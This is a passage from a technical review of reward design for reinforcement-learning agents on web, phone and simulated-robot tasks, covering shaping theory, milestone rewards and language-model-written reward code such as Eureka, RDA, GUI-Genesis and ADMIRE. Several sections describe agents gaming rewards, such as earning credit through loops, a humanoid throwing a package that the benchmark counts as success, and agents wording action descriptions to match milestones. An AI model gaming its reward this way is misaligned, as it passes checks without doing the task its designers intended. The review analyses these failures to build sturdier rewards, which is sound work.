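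For cases with no oracle, the researchers had a simple program fill in forms at random and trained a second network to work out which instruction each completed form would satisfy. This produced new tasks with known answers, which supplied the dense reward. The second network got about 4% of its instructions wrong, but an agent trained this way still completed 99% of the original flight tasks. Gur, Jaques and colleagues later used a similar reward on automatically generated websites, where each of the N fields was worth 1/N if filled in correctly (*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, 2021).

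### Does their formula satisfy the theorem?

Gur and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem, but their extra reward is

γ(Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

The theorem requires γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The discount factor should apply only to the next potential, and here it applies to both. The two formulas are the same if γ is 1. Otherwise, a little algebra shows that

γ(Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s)

The last term rewards the agent at every step for the potential it already has, a smaller version of the reward for lingering on a finished form. The terms in the middle of the discounted sum no longer cancel, so a loop can earn reward. With γ at 0.9, entering the correct date earns 0.30. Erasing it on the next action brings a penalty of 0.30, which discounting reduces to 0.27, so the two actions together earn 0.03. With the theorem's formula, the penalty for erasing is 0.33, or 0.30 after discounting, and the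 two actions together earn exactly nothing.

In this task the error is probably harmless. The loop adds 0.03 to the reward, but its two actions incur a penalty of 0.2, so the agent does better by entering the date and leaving it there. This protection comes from the per-action penalty rather than the theorem, so a designer who copied the formula without the penalty would have no guarantee against such loops.

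More importantly, the paper also gives no rule for setting the final potential to zero. If the agent had to give back its reward for progress, two correct fields followed by a failed submission would total −1.3, which is worse than the −1.1 for submitting at once. Trying and failing beats submitting at once only because the agent keeps its partial credit. Q-learning updates its estimates after single steps, so the exact version of shaping might still have helped, but Gur and colleagues didn't test it. Their results are good evidence that a dense reward can make a long form learnable, but they don't test the shaping theorem, and its guarantee doesn't cover them.

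A more recent method for web tasks also departs from the theorem, this time openly. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reward the difference between two predictions of progress, without discounting the later one. They present this as practical rather than classical shaping, because nobody knows the true potentials for a website.

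### Paying for change or for accumulated progress

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward directly. Its agent sees a series of images one at a time, uses tools to find objects, read text or measure poses, stores notes, and answers a question after the images are gone. Most of these tasks aren't computer tasks in the sense used so far. Recorded Android screens appear in 17 of the 200 episodes in the main test set and 54 of the 200 in a held-out set. The comparison is still relevant because the reward has the same structure as a milestone reward for software.

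Each task has a graph of sub-goals in which arrows mark prerequisites. A program counts a sub-goal as verified only if its own evidence is valid and all the sub-goals before it are verified. For example, a note containing a word from a photo counts only if it refers to the successful tool call that read the word. If the agent overwrites a note, the note and everything that depends on it stop counting. The potential is essentially the share of verified sub-goals, plus some credit for finding the right notes before the rest of the evidence is in place. The reward for each action is

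rₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁ − eₜ/|V|

Here eₜ is 1 if the action was an error and 0 otherwise, and |V| is the number of sub-goals. The penalty for an error equals the average reward for a sub-goal.

Chen and colleagues show that rewarding an agent with the current potential after every action can favor one that never finishes the task. Suppose a task lasts 30 actions and has ten sub-goals, one of which is the final answer, and the potential is the fraction of sub-goals verified. An agent that verifies nine sub-goals with its first action and then makes no progress collects 0.9 × 30, or 27. An agent that progresses steadily and completes the task on the last action collects only 15.5. If the reward is instead the change in potential, the first agent collects 0.9 and the second collects 1.

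Chen and colleagues also prove that if a reward depends on the potential before and after an action, and every loop must earn zero, the reward has to be a difference between two values, one for each level of progress. For a loop from 0 to *a* to *b* and back to 0, the move from *a* to *b* must earn the reward for going from 0 to *b* minus the reward for going from 0 to *a*.

One study trained a 3-billion-parameter model under five versions of the reward, with the same amount of training for each. Strict completion means the final answer is correct and the agent has verified every sub-goal.

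| Reward during training | Strict completion, 500 episodes | Strict completion, 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress, full graph | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Change in progress, no prerequisites | 25.2% | 14.5% |
| Change in progress, no prerequisites for the answer | 23.4% | 14.5% |
| No progress reward | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Accumulated progress | 22.6% | 12.0% |

Rewarding changes in progress beat rewarding accumulated progress by 3.2 points on the larger test set (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6). The interval accounts for the choice of test episodes but not for variation between training runs, which may be just as large. Rewarding accumulated progress did slightly worse than giving no progress reward, but the gap was six episodes out of 500 and could easily be chance.

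The evidence for the prerequisite graph is weaker. Removing all the prerequisites lowered the score by 0.6 points, or three episodes. Removing only those for the final answer apparently lowered it more, which is hard to explain except as noise. A graph with random arrows scored 24.6%. On the 500 episodes, the agent trained without a progress reward completed fewer tasks than the agent trained with one, but verified a larger share of the sub-goals (54.1% against 51.8%).

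How the training algorithm used the reward mattered more in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. Standard GRPO, with a reward for the final answer and one score per attempt, reached 48.5% strict completion on the main test set. Adding the graph reward alone raised this to 54.0%, and scoring individual actions instead of whole attempts alone raised it to 53.5%. Together they raised it to 60.0%. This fits the telescoping sum, because adding up the changes over an attempt leaves only the final progress and loses the information about which action produced it.

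Rewarding changes in progress also limits the harm from faulty tests. If a program wrongly counts a sub-goal as verified for a whole episode, the agent gets the credit only once, instead of after every action as it would if the reward were accumulated progress.

### Practical defenses

The simplest defense is to reward each milestone only once, as *AppBuddy* does with its flags. The agent then gains nothing by repeating a milestone in a loop, but it keeps its reward after undoing the work. Rewarding the change in the current state instead removes that reward when the agent undoes the work.

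A designer can combine the two. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, rewards changes in distance to each target and gives each completion bonus only once. A screwed-in bulb stays in place, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for standing next to it until time ran out. Each of the four progress terms also has a maximum of 5 or 10 points per episode, however long the episode lasts.

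Such a limit is most useful when it keeps the total for partial progress below the reward for success. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, use this defense in training agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database from the command line. Their total reward for an attempt is

R = 1[task passed] + 0.25 · Φ(final state)

They keep the final potential so that the agent can still learn from a failed attempt. Since Φ is at most 1, a failed attempt earns at most 0.25, while a successful one earns 1.25.

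In one group of eight attempts at a database task, none passed, so an outcome reward would have given all of them 0. The progress term gave them different scores. The best attempt built a complete database but never submitted it, and earned 0.25. Training on this group would reinforce building the database, but nothing in the group would teach the agent to submit it.

The limit doesn't always stop the agent from preferring partial credit to a chance of passing. Suppose it can choose a risky repair that passes 10% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing useful, or a safe one that always reaches a potential of 0.9 but never passes. With a weight of 0.25, the risky repair earns 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 on average and the safe one earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the agent would give up its 10% success rate for reliable partial credit. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when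 results are uncertain. With a weight of 0.1, the risky repair would earn more, 0.11 compared with 0.09.

Another defense is to phase out the shaping reward during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm called PIES that does this, so that by the end of training the agent learns only from the task's own reward. This works with any shaping reward, including one that would change the best policy if it stayed. But by the time the shaping reward is gone, the agent must succeed often enough to learn from outcomes, and it needs time to unlearn any bad habits it picked up earlier.

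Fading out the extra reward works poorly with GRPO. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO scales the extra reward up to full strength, however small its weight. The reward's influence on those groups therefore stays nearly constant as the weight falls, then disappears when the weight reaches zero. A designer could instead apply the extra reward to a shrinking share of the groups.

All of these defenses assume that the potential measures real progress. If an agent keeps its final potential, a test that accepts `600` in place of `60` rewards the agent for a wrong amount, whether it gives the reward once or for the change in potential. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues therefore test each task before using it by making 14 attempts to get credit for progress without doing the work. They accept the task only if every attempt scores zero. They also cap the credit for each stage at the lowest score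 among that stage and its prerequisites, so a polished final report built on a broken database gets little credit.

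## Can a language model write the reward code?

On simulated robots, language models have written dense rewards that train better controllers than rewards written by human experts do, usually by trying dozens of versions and keeping the best. There is much less evidence for computer tasks. The robot experiments are still useful because they show that the method depends on conditions that ordinary software often lacks.

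### How Eureka searches for a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for most later work. Their system used GPT-4 and ran in a loop:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines the observable variables, such as the position of each fingertip. GPT-4 receives this code, a description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards.
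2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each returns a total reward and the value of every component in it.
3. The system trains one agent with PPO on each reward that runs. It then scores the agent with a separate *fitness function*, such as running speed or success rate.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward of the round, with a record of how its components and the fitness changed during training.
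5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. The search stops after five rounds.

One search therefore tests up to 80 rewards, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task. The record of the components shows GPT-4 which parts of the reward the agent responded to. If a component stays flat throughout training, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When GPT-4 received only the fitness, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

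The paper prints a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, along with GPT-4's revisions. The first version simply adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earns more for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaces this with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when a finger touches the object. GPT-4 also added a penalty for turning the object too fast. When the speed *v* is above 0.5, the penalty is:

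0.2 · exp(−5 · (v − 0.5))

The penalty is 0.2 just above the speed limit but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so it almost disappears at the speeds it should discourage most. The search evaluates a reward only by the agent trained with it, so a mistake in the code can survive if it does little harm.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with the dense rewards supplied with 29 simulated tasks, written by the researchers who had designed those tasks. The paper's abstract reports that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, or 24 of the 29. The detailed results give the same total for tasks on which it did better *or* about equally well. The average improvement was 52% on this scale:

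score = (generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each term is the fitness of an agent trained on that reward, and the "sparse" reward is the fitness function itself. If the sparse reward gives a fitness of 2, the human reward 6 and the generated reward 8, the score is 1.5. A few tasks had extreme scores, so the researchers limited every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. PPO's settings favored the human rewards. But Eureka chose its best reward from many candidates using the same fitness function as the final comparison, while the human rewards got no further tuning. When Eureka started from a human reward, it did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the study by Booth and colleagues, in which experts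 had trouble with a four-number reward.

One search took less than a day on eight A100 GPUs because the simulator runs many robots in parallel on a GPU and can speed up training by up to a factor of 1,000.

### A description of the environment and a human viewer

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relies less on search and more on a good description of the environment. An expert writes a short, commented Python outline of the robot, the objects and their properties. GPT-4 receives this outline, a list of useful mathematical functions and, optionally, a finished reward for a similar task, and writes a single reward. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

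Text2Reward lets a person watch a video of the trained robot and comment on it in ordinary language, rather than using a fitness function to choose between candidates. For example, a four-legged robot trained on the instruction "lie down" lay on its back, and a comment about which way up its body should be was enough to correct the reward. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started with a finished example. The gains were smaller without the example.

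Rewards generated without human comments did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks. The success at opening a cabinet door came partly from making the task easier. GPT-4 left out the final stage, in which the robot holds the door still, so the robot learned faster. Training one controller took half an hour to 10 hours, depending on the task, on a machine with one GPU.

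### Tree search and reusable parts

Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the previous one, so it drops ideas that start badly but could have improved. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward and its training results in a tree. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which reward to develop next, balancing high-scoring rewards against rarely tried branches. The language model then changes that reward's structure or weights, borrows parts from other successful rewards, builds on the history of the branch, or tries something different.

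Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with human rewards, sparse rewards, Eureka and Revolve (an evolutionary method that combines parts of earlier rewards) on 17 simulated robot tasks. On seven of them, each automatic method could try 80 rewards per task. The table shows average scores on these seven tasks with GPT-4o, on the same scale as before but without the limit of 3. The last column is recalculated from the paper's results for individual tasks.

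| Reward | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Revolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

Most of the advantage over human rewards comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human reward scored 0.11 and the sparse reward 0.04. The formula divides by the difference between those two scores, which is only 0.07, so RF-Agent's result of 0.79 becomes a score of 10.7. On the other six tasks, the generated rewards are still better on average, but by a much smaller margin.

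A better search seems to help most when the language model writing the reward code is weak. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka averaged 0.63, below the human rewards, while RF-Agent averaged 1.70. If we again leave out the cabinet task, RF-Agent's lead over Eureka was about 0.4 with the smaller model and 0.15 with the larger one.

On the other ten tasks, which require two robot hands, each method could try 512 rewards. RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human-written rewards even on tasks where those rewards worked well, such as stacking blocks. On several of these, Eureka and Revolve reached less than half the success rate of the human-written rewards. Gao and colleagues used four RTX 3090 graphics cards and acknowledge that the method is slow and needs a lot of computation, because each candidate reward requires its own training run.

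In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) store individual reward components instead of whole reward functions. Their system reuses components that worked and returns to the previous set if every new version does clearly worse. On 17 simulated tasks, it beat strong automatic baselines by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. They also report that the earlier methods' performance swings widely from one round to the next, so extra rounds don't reliably improve a reward.

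### Succeeding in the wrong way

A fitness function covers only what its author thought to measure, and a search can end up favoring rewards that exploit the gaps. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, keeping contact with it and pushing it to a target. With the reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to the target, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

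Their own system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide the instruction into subtasks and to watch videos of the trained agents. GPT-5 scores each subtask from 0 to 1, explains what went wrong and revises the reward. In one round, the humanoid was pushing the package with its upper body. RDA changed the reward for moving the package forward to:

forward reward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand leaves the package, the minimum is 0 and forward movement earns nothing.

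Lee and colleagues measured success and obedience to the instruction separately. The benchmark decides whether an attempt succeeded. For what they call alignment, GPT-4.1 watches five videos of each agent and rates how well it followed the instruction, on a scale rescaled to 0–1. These are the averages for 12 short tasks with a robot arm:

| Reward | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Human, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 |
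| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The difference was greater on four longer humanoid tasks. RDA scored 0.42 for success and 0.70 for alignment. Eureka's success rate was slightly higher, but its alignment score was only 0.47. Human-designed rewards scored 0.08 for success and 0.25 for alignment.

The alignment scores may favor RDA, because one OpenAI model guided its search by watching videos and another graded the results the same way. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) show in *ROOT* that a video model's rating can conflict with a direct measurement. They compared their system, which also uses video feedback, with earlier methods on seven simulated walking and running tasks. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl sideways like a crab. A video model rated ROOT at 4.44 out of 5 and Text2Reward at 2.72, but Text2Reward scored higher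 on a measure of foot contacts, 65% to 48%. Over several tasks, people preferred ROOT's results in 51–63% of comparisons with other methods, a fairly small advantage.

RDA ran for five rounds. On the robot-arm tasks, it tried four candidate rewards per round, with 50 million simulated steps of training in 2,048 parallel copies of the environment. If every candidate trained for the full 50 million steps, one search used a billion steps. On the humanoid tasks, it tried eight candidates per round, with 10 million steps of training. In a test on two tasks, reducing the number of candidates per round from eight to one lowered the success rate from 1.0 to 0.2.

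### Searching without a fitness function

Some goals, such as good sportsmanship, are hard to write as a formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) at Sony gave their system only a written goal, which was to win races in the racing game while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, and the system trains agents on five of them. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, then compares every pair of agents using driving data and video, and a statistical model turns these ten comparisons into a ranking. A person comments on the best agent before the next round.

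The researchers ran the system ten times, with four rounds in each run, and compared the results with those of GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over time. An agent was valid if it kept its time in contact with other cars and its time off the track within limits taken from GT Sophy's results.

| Method | Valid agents | Better finishing position than GT Sophy |
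|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, with a model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model's comparisons agreed with people's 74% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79% of the time. With video alone, the model's agreement fell to 63%, so it relied heavily on the driving data. The model was fairly good at choosing between agents, but replacing the person's comments with its own still cut the number of valid agents from ten to three. Short comments from a person seem to have guided the search better than the model's did.

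Training a standard GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on one A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each search trained 20 agents for a fifth as long. That comes to about 40 days on the same equipment, plus ten days for the final agent.

### Building an app together with its reward

For computer tasks, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, avoid the problem of reading an unfamiliar app's data by having a language model build a copy of the app. They worked with mini-apps inside WeChat, such as shops and food-delivery services. The process has four steps:

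1. An existing agent attempts the task in the real app and saves its screenshots and actions. A failed attempt is also useful because it shows what the app looks like and how its pages connect.
2. A code-writing model builds a small web app for this one task, with a local database in place of the company's servers.
3. The model adds a function called `calculate_reward()`, which reads the new app's internal data.
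4. The model reviews its own code and writes a script that carries out the task correctly, to check that the buttons work and the reward responds. If the test fails, the model tries again, up to five attempts in total.

For the task "order a beef burger without onions," the paper gives this example of a reward:

r = α · 1[cart contains a burger] + (1 − α) · 1[cart contains no onions]

The weight α is between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues point out that when α is 0.5, the right burger with the wrong modification earns 0.5. However, an empty cart also satisfies half of the formula, because it contains no onions.

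| Cart at the end | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Burger with onions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Burger without onions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, an agent that never opens the menu gets the same reward as one that finds the right burger but forgets about the onions. If a GRPO group contains only these two results, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from finding the burger. With α at 0.3, training would favor leaving the cart empty. Rewarding the *change* in the score removes the credit for an empty cart, but the two results still tie at equal weights.

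Raising α to 0.8 puts them in the right order. A safer solution is to count the onions only once there is a burger:

r = α · 1[burger in cart] + (1 − α) · 1[burger in cart and no onions on it]

An empty cart now earns 0, a burger with onions earns α, and the correct burger earns 1. RDA's reward for the package similarly counts forward movement only if both hands are in place. The corrected formula still checks only the cart, but the task was to *order* the burger, so an agent that stops before checkout would get full credit.

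This formula is an illustration, and the functions in the training apps may be better. But a test that follows only the correct route wouldn't catch either mistake, because that route earns the full reward under all of these formulas. To find them, the test would also have to include runs that leave the cart empty, choose the wrong burger, and stop before checkout. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues run tests of this kind by trying to earn credit without doing the work.

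The model built 1,118 apps for about $302. On the first attempt, 27% passed the test, and 17% failed all five attempts. Cao and colleagues kept the last version of each app that never passed so that the set of tasks would match that of the real apps. Some agents therefore trained on apps whose rewards may not have worked at all.

### Results on the real apps

Cao and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 969 tasks, then tested it on 149 different tasks in the real WeChat apps. People judged whether each attempt succeeded.

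| Training | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 36.91% | 55 |
| Real apps, scored by a vision-language model | 40.94% | 61 |
| Generated apps, scored by a vision-language model | 41.61% | 62 |
| Generated apps, scored by generated code | 42.28% | 63 |

The paper emphasizes relative gains of 14.54% over the untrained model and 3.27% over training in the real apps, which amount to eight tasks and two tasks. The generated code beat the vision-language model by one task, too small a difference to show that it gives a better reward. The stronger finding is that agents trained only in copies of the apps did about as well in the real apps as agents trained there.

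The experiment also doesn't test a stepwise reward. `calculate_reward()` can return partial credit, but the training used GRPO with one score for each complete attempt. A designer could run the function after every action and reward the change in its value. If the function were wrong, the agent in the burger example would get nothing for adding the default burger and the whole reward for the task when it removed the onions.

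In the generated versions of the 149 test tasks, the vision-language model judged that the untrained agent succeeded 64% of the time, while the generated code gave it full credit 39% of the time. People judged that it succeeded 37% of the time in the real apps. This suggests that the vision-language model was too generous, and it is some evidence that the generated checks are accurate. But the code and the people judged different attempts in different apps, so the similar averages don't establish that the code was right in each case.

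Cao and colleagues also compared the two automatic judges on the same attempts. Of 1,000 attempts that the vision-language model had marked as failures, the code scored 75% between 0 and 0.6. Of 1,000 marked as successes, it scored more than 75% above 0.8. The judges broadly agreed but differed on a substantial minority of attempts. Without human verdicts on those attempts, the figures don't give an error rate for either judge.

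### What the search needs from software

Eureka's loop depends on simulation that takes little compute, variables that the reward code can read, and a known test of success. A simulated robot provides all three, but most software doesn't.

Simulation has to be cheap and fast because each candidate reward requires a new training run. Cao and colleagues estimate that 12,000 attempts in real apps, about one pass through their training tasks, cost over $28,000, mostly for renting phones. Testing 80 rewards, as Eureka does, would cost more than $2.2 million at one pass each. Generated apps remove the rental cost, but an attempt still takes about six minutes because the agent's language model has to run. The agents are also much larger than Eureka's robot controllers. One training run in Eureka needed at most 8 gigabytes of GPU memory, while the weights alone of a 32-billion-parameter model take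 about 64 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format.

A language-model agent starts with considerable knowledge of software and may need fewer attempts than a robot controller that starts from nothing, so a smaller search could be practical. The designer could also test candidate rewards on saved attempts, without new training, and reject any that score a failed attempt higher than a successful one. The Gran Turismo system uses a similar filter, but its researchers found that the filter was clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, which is more than their searches collected.

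Readable variables are just as important. In Eureka's simulator, the fingertip's position is already a named variable. For Gran Turismo, the researchers supplied a list of variables, which they say they took care to name and comment well. Ordinary apps rarely come with such a list, so GUI-Genesis creates new variables in a copy of the app. The trained agent can then work in the real app, but the reward function can't, because the real app doesn't expose the same data.

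The search also needs a way to tell which trained agent is best. Benchmarks such as AndroidWorld have hand-written success tests, so a language model could search for milestone rewards there and use the test as its fitness function. For a new task, the model would have to write the success test as well. If it misreads the instruction, it may make the same mistake in the test, the reward and the script that checks both.

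Work on physical robots suggests one way to get an independent check. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a few minutes of recordings of successful and failed attempts. The agents wrote programs to tell the two apart, and used the programs' accuracy on the recordings to improve them. For inserting a pin into a hole, the resulting program combined the pin's visual alignment, the height of the robot's hand and an estimate of the force. The agents also wrote code to reset the scene, and people reviewed both kinds of code before training began.

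The same method could work for software, where restoring a saved copy of a virtual machine is easier than resetting a table of objects. A person would label some attempts as successes or failures, and a coding model would write the check and test it on attempts it hadn't seen. That test would also give an error rate, which the comparison between two automatic judges can't provide. ENPIRE's checks give only success or failure, so a stepwise reward would also need milestone labels.

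Eureka may also be less valuable for software than for robots. It automates the slow work of choosing weights, but the harder part of designing a milestone reward is usually finding reliable evidence for each milestone. A coding model can help with that by reading an app's source code or database and writing the tests, without training any agents. Someone still has to check that the tests are correct, using both failed and successful attempts.

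## Can milestones be taken from successful runs?

A successful run contains every step the task required, and usually some unnecessary ones. If a program can tell them apart, nobody has to write a list of milestones for each task. In the best available comparison, phone agents trained with milestones extracted this way did about as well as those trained with milestones written by people. But the method can't start until someone or something has completed the task once.

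The comparison comes from *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, in which Zheng, Mo and colleagues describe a system called ADMIRE. It works in four steps:

1. The agent attempts each AndroidWorld task eight times, and the benchmark's own test decides which attempts succeeded.
2. After the first success, GPT-4o receives the instruction, the screenshots and a description of each action, and writes a short list of the essential steps. It replaces details with placeholders, as in "Input `<Name>` as the note name," so that the list also fits other versions of the task.
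3. In each attempt, a pointer marks the next milestone on the list. After every action, a small language model called Sentence-BERT converts the description of the action and the text of that milestone into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). If the similarity of the vectors is above 0.75, the milestone counts as reached and the pointer moves to the next one.
4. When the agent succeeds again, GPT-4o compares the new run with the list. It keeps the list unless the new run shows a better route, such as using a search box instead of scrolling.

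The pointer makes the list work like a reward machine with a single path, so an agent can't get credit for the third milestone before it reaches the second.

### Scoring a failed run

ADMIRE rewards successful and failed runs differently. In a successful run, each step that reaches a milestone earns its similarity score *s*, and the other steps earn no milestone reward. In a failed run, every step earns a share of the progress so far:

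milestone reward = k/K + 0.5 · s, if the step reaches a milestone
milestone reward = k/K, otherwise

Here K is the number of milestones on the list and k is the number reached so far. The system multiplies the milestone reward by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per training epoch, then adds the result to the outcome reward. The outcome reward is 1 for every step of a successful run and 0 for every step of a failed one. The system subtracts 0.5 for an action with invalid syntax.

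Suppose an agent has to add Ana to a phone's contacts, and the milestones are opening the Contacts app, tapping the button for a new contact, entering the name and saving. The agent enters the name but presses Back instead of Save. For the last column, suppose the group contains one other attempt, which took six steps and reached no milestones.

| Action | Similarity to next milestone | k/K | Milestone reward | Advantage |
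|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Contacts | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.76 |
| Tap the search icon | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| Tap "New contact" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.94 | +1.32 |
| Enter "Ana" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.15 | +1.82 |
| Press Back | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.87 |
| End the task | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.87 |

With an outcome reward alone, all 12 steps in the group would have an advantage of 0. ADMIRE reinforces the three useful steps and discourages the detour through the search icon. But it also reinforces pressing Back, the mistake that lost the contact, because k/K doesn't fall when the agent undoes its work. In the *ViStep-RL* experiments, rewarding accumulated progress in this way did worse than rewarding changes in progress. ADMIRE compares single steps instead of adding them up, so an agent can't build up a large total by waiting, but every step it takes after the third milestone still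 scores above this group's average.

GRPO cancels the 0.3 weight on failed runs when every attempt in a group fails, so the weight matters only in groups with both failures and successes. In those groups, a step in a failed run receives at most 0.45 (0.3 × 1.5), while a correctly formatted step in a successful run receives at least 1.

That limit assumes each milestone counts once. In the published pseudocode, the pointer stays on the last milestone after the agent reaches it, and k rises with each new match. An agent that kept pressing Save in a failed run could therefore push k/K above 1. A flag that lets the last milestone count only once would prevent this.

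Despite its flaws, the k/K term seems to matter. When Zheng and colleagues removed it from failed runs, performance fell more than with any other change they tested. Adding it to successful runs also lowered performance. Keeping the milestone weight constant instead of shrinking it didn't, which fits how GRPO rescales rewards. They didn't report a version that rewards the change in k/K.

### Automatic milestones compared with human ones

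For the comparison, people wrote milestones under the same instructions as GPT-4o, and these lists stayed fixed during training. Zheng and colleagues also trained agents with an outcome reward alone and with a process reward, for which GPT-4o judged whether each step was helpful. They used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The agents trained in AndroidWorld, so their results on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 small web tasks inside an Android app, show how well their skills transfer. The table gives success rates in percent.

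| Reward | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Outcome only | 26.7 | 55.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Process reward | 27.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| Human milestones, fixed | 28.4 | 55.6 | 41.4 | 63.0 |
| Automatic milestones, fixed | 27.6 | 54.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Automatic milestones, revised (ADMIRE) | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

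ADMIRE beat the human milestones in three of the four columns, but the margins were small. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, it led by three tasks with each model. On MobileMiniWob++, the human milestones led by about two tasks with the larger model.

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Suppose two agents get different results on 15 tasks, with one succeeding on nine and the other on the remaining six. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 61% of the time. ADMIRE led by three tasks with both models, which makes chance only a slightly less likely explanation.

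Other experimental choices mattered as much as who wrote the milestones. Raising the initial milestone weight from 0.3 to 0.45 increased the larger model's score on MobileMiniWob++ from 61.1% to 63.3%, slightly above its score with human-written milestones.

The milestones in the "automatic, fixed" row came from the larger model's training and stayed the same while the smaller model trained. They did about as well as the fixed human ones, differing by one task on AndroidWorld. This suggests that GPT-4o's lists are roughly as good as people's, and that any advantage ADMIRE has comes from revising them.

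One case study supports this explanation. On a task that involved deleting a note, agents with a fixed list often reached the first two milestones but rarely the later ones, because they had found a route that the list didn't cover. With a revised list, they kept reaching all four. People could revise their lists too, but the experiment didn't test this.

Even a tie would be useful to designers, since the automatic method saves them from writing the lists. Human reviewers rated the final lists 4.42 out of 5 on average, and fewer than 5% of the lists described elements that didn't exist. The designer still needs a reliable test of success for every task, because a run that passes a faulty test would supply milestones for the wrong result.

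The evidence that milestones beat an outcome reward is somewhat stronger. On AndroidWorld, ADMIRE beat the outcome reward by five tasks with each model, and the paper marks ADMIRE's scores in this comparison as statistically significant. In WebShop, a simulated online store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 57.0% of the time with ADMIRE and 50.0% with an outcome reward.

Zheng and colleagues emphasize the 21 hard tasks, of which the larger model completed four (19.0%) with ADMIRE, three (14.3%) with a process reward or no reinforcement learning, and two (9.5%) with an outcome reward. But the breakdown by difficulty is inconsistent with the main results. It implies that the agent trained with the outcome reward completed 42 of the 116 tasks, while its overall score of 39.7% implies 46. This four-task difference is larger than ADMIRE's lead over the human milestones.

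### Matching words without checking the screen

ADMIRE decides whether the agent has reached a milestone by comparing the milestone's text with a description of the action, without checking what the action did. If the description reads "tap the Add button," it matches the milestone even if the click landed on Delete or the app didn't respond. The paper's prompt for the process reward includes this example and instructs GPT-4o to answer "no," which it can do because it is given the screenshots. If the agent writes its own descriptions, it could also learn to word them like milestones.

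Zheng and colleagues tested the matching on 500 human-labeled pairs of milestones and action descriptions. It was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o given the same text. They chose the threshold of 0.75 because it did best on these pairs, so accuracy on new pairs may be somewhat lower. The labels record only whether the texts match, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the action worked.

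The pointer rules out some false matches, but if the program fails to recognize the first milestone, the agent can't get credit for any of the others. If each correct action had an 81% chance of matching, an agent that completed four milestones in order would get credit for all four only 43% of the time.

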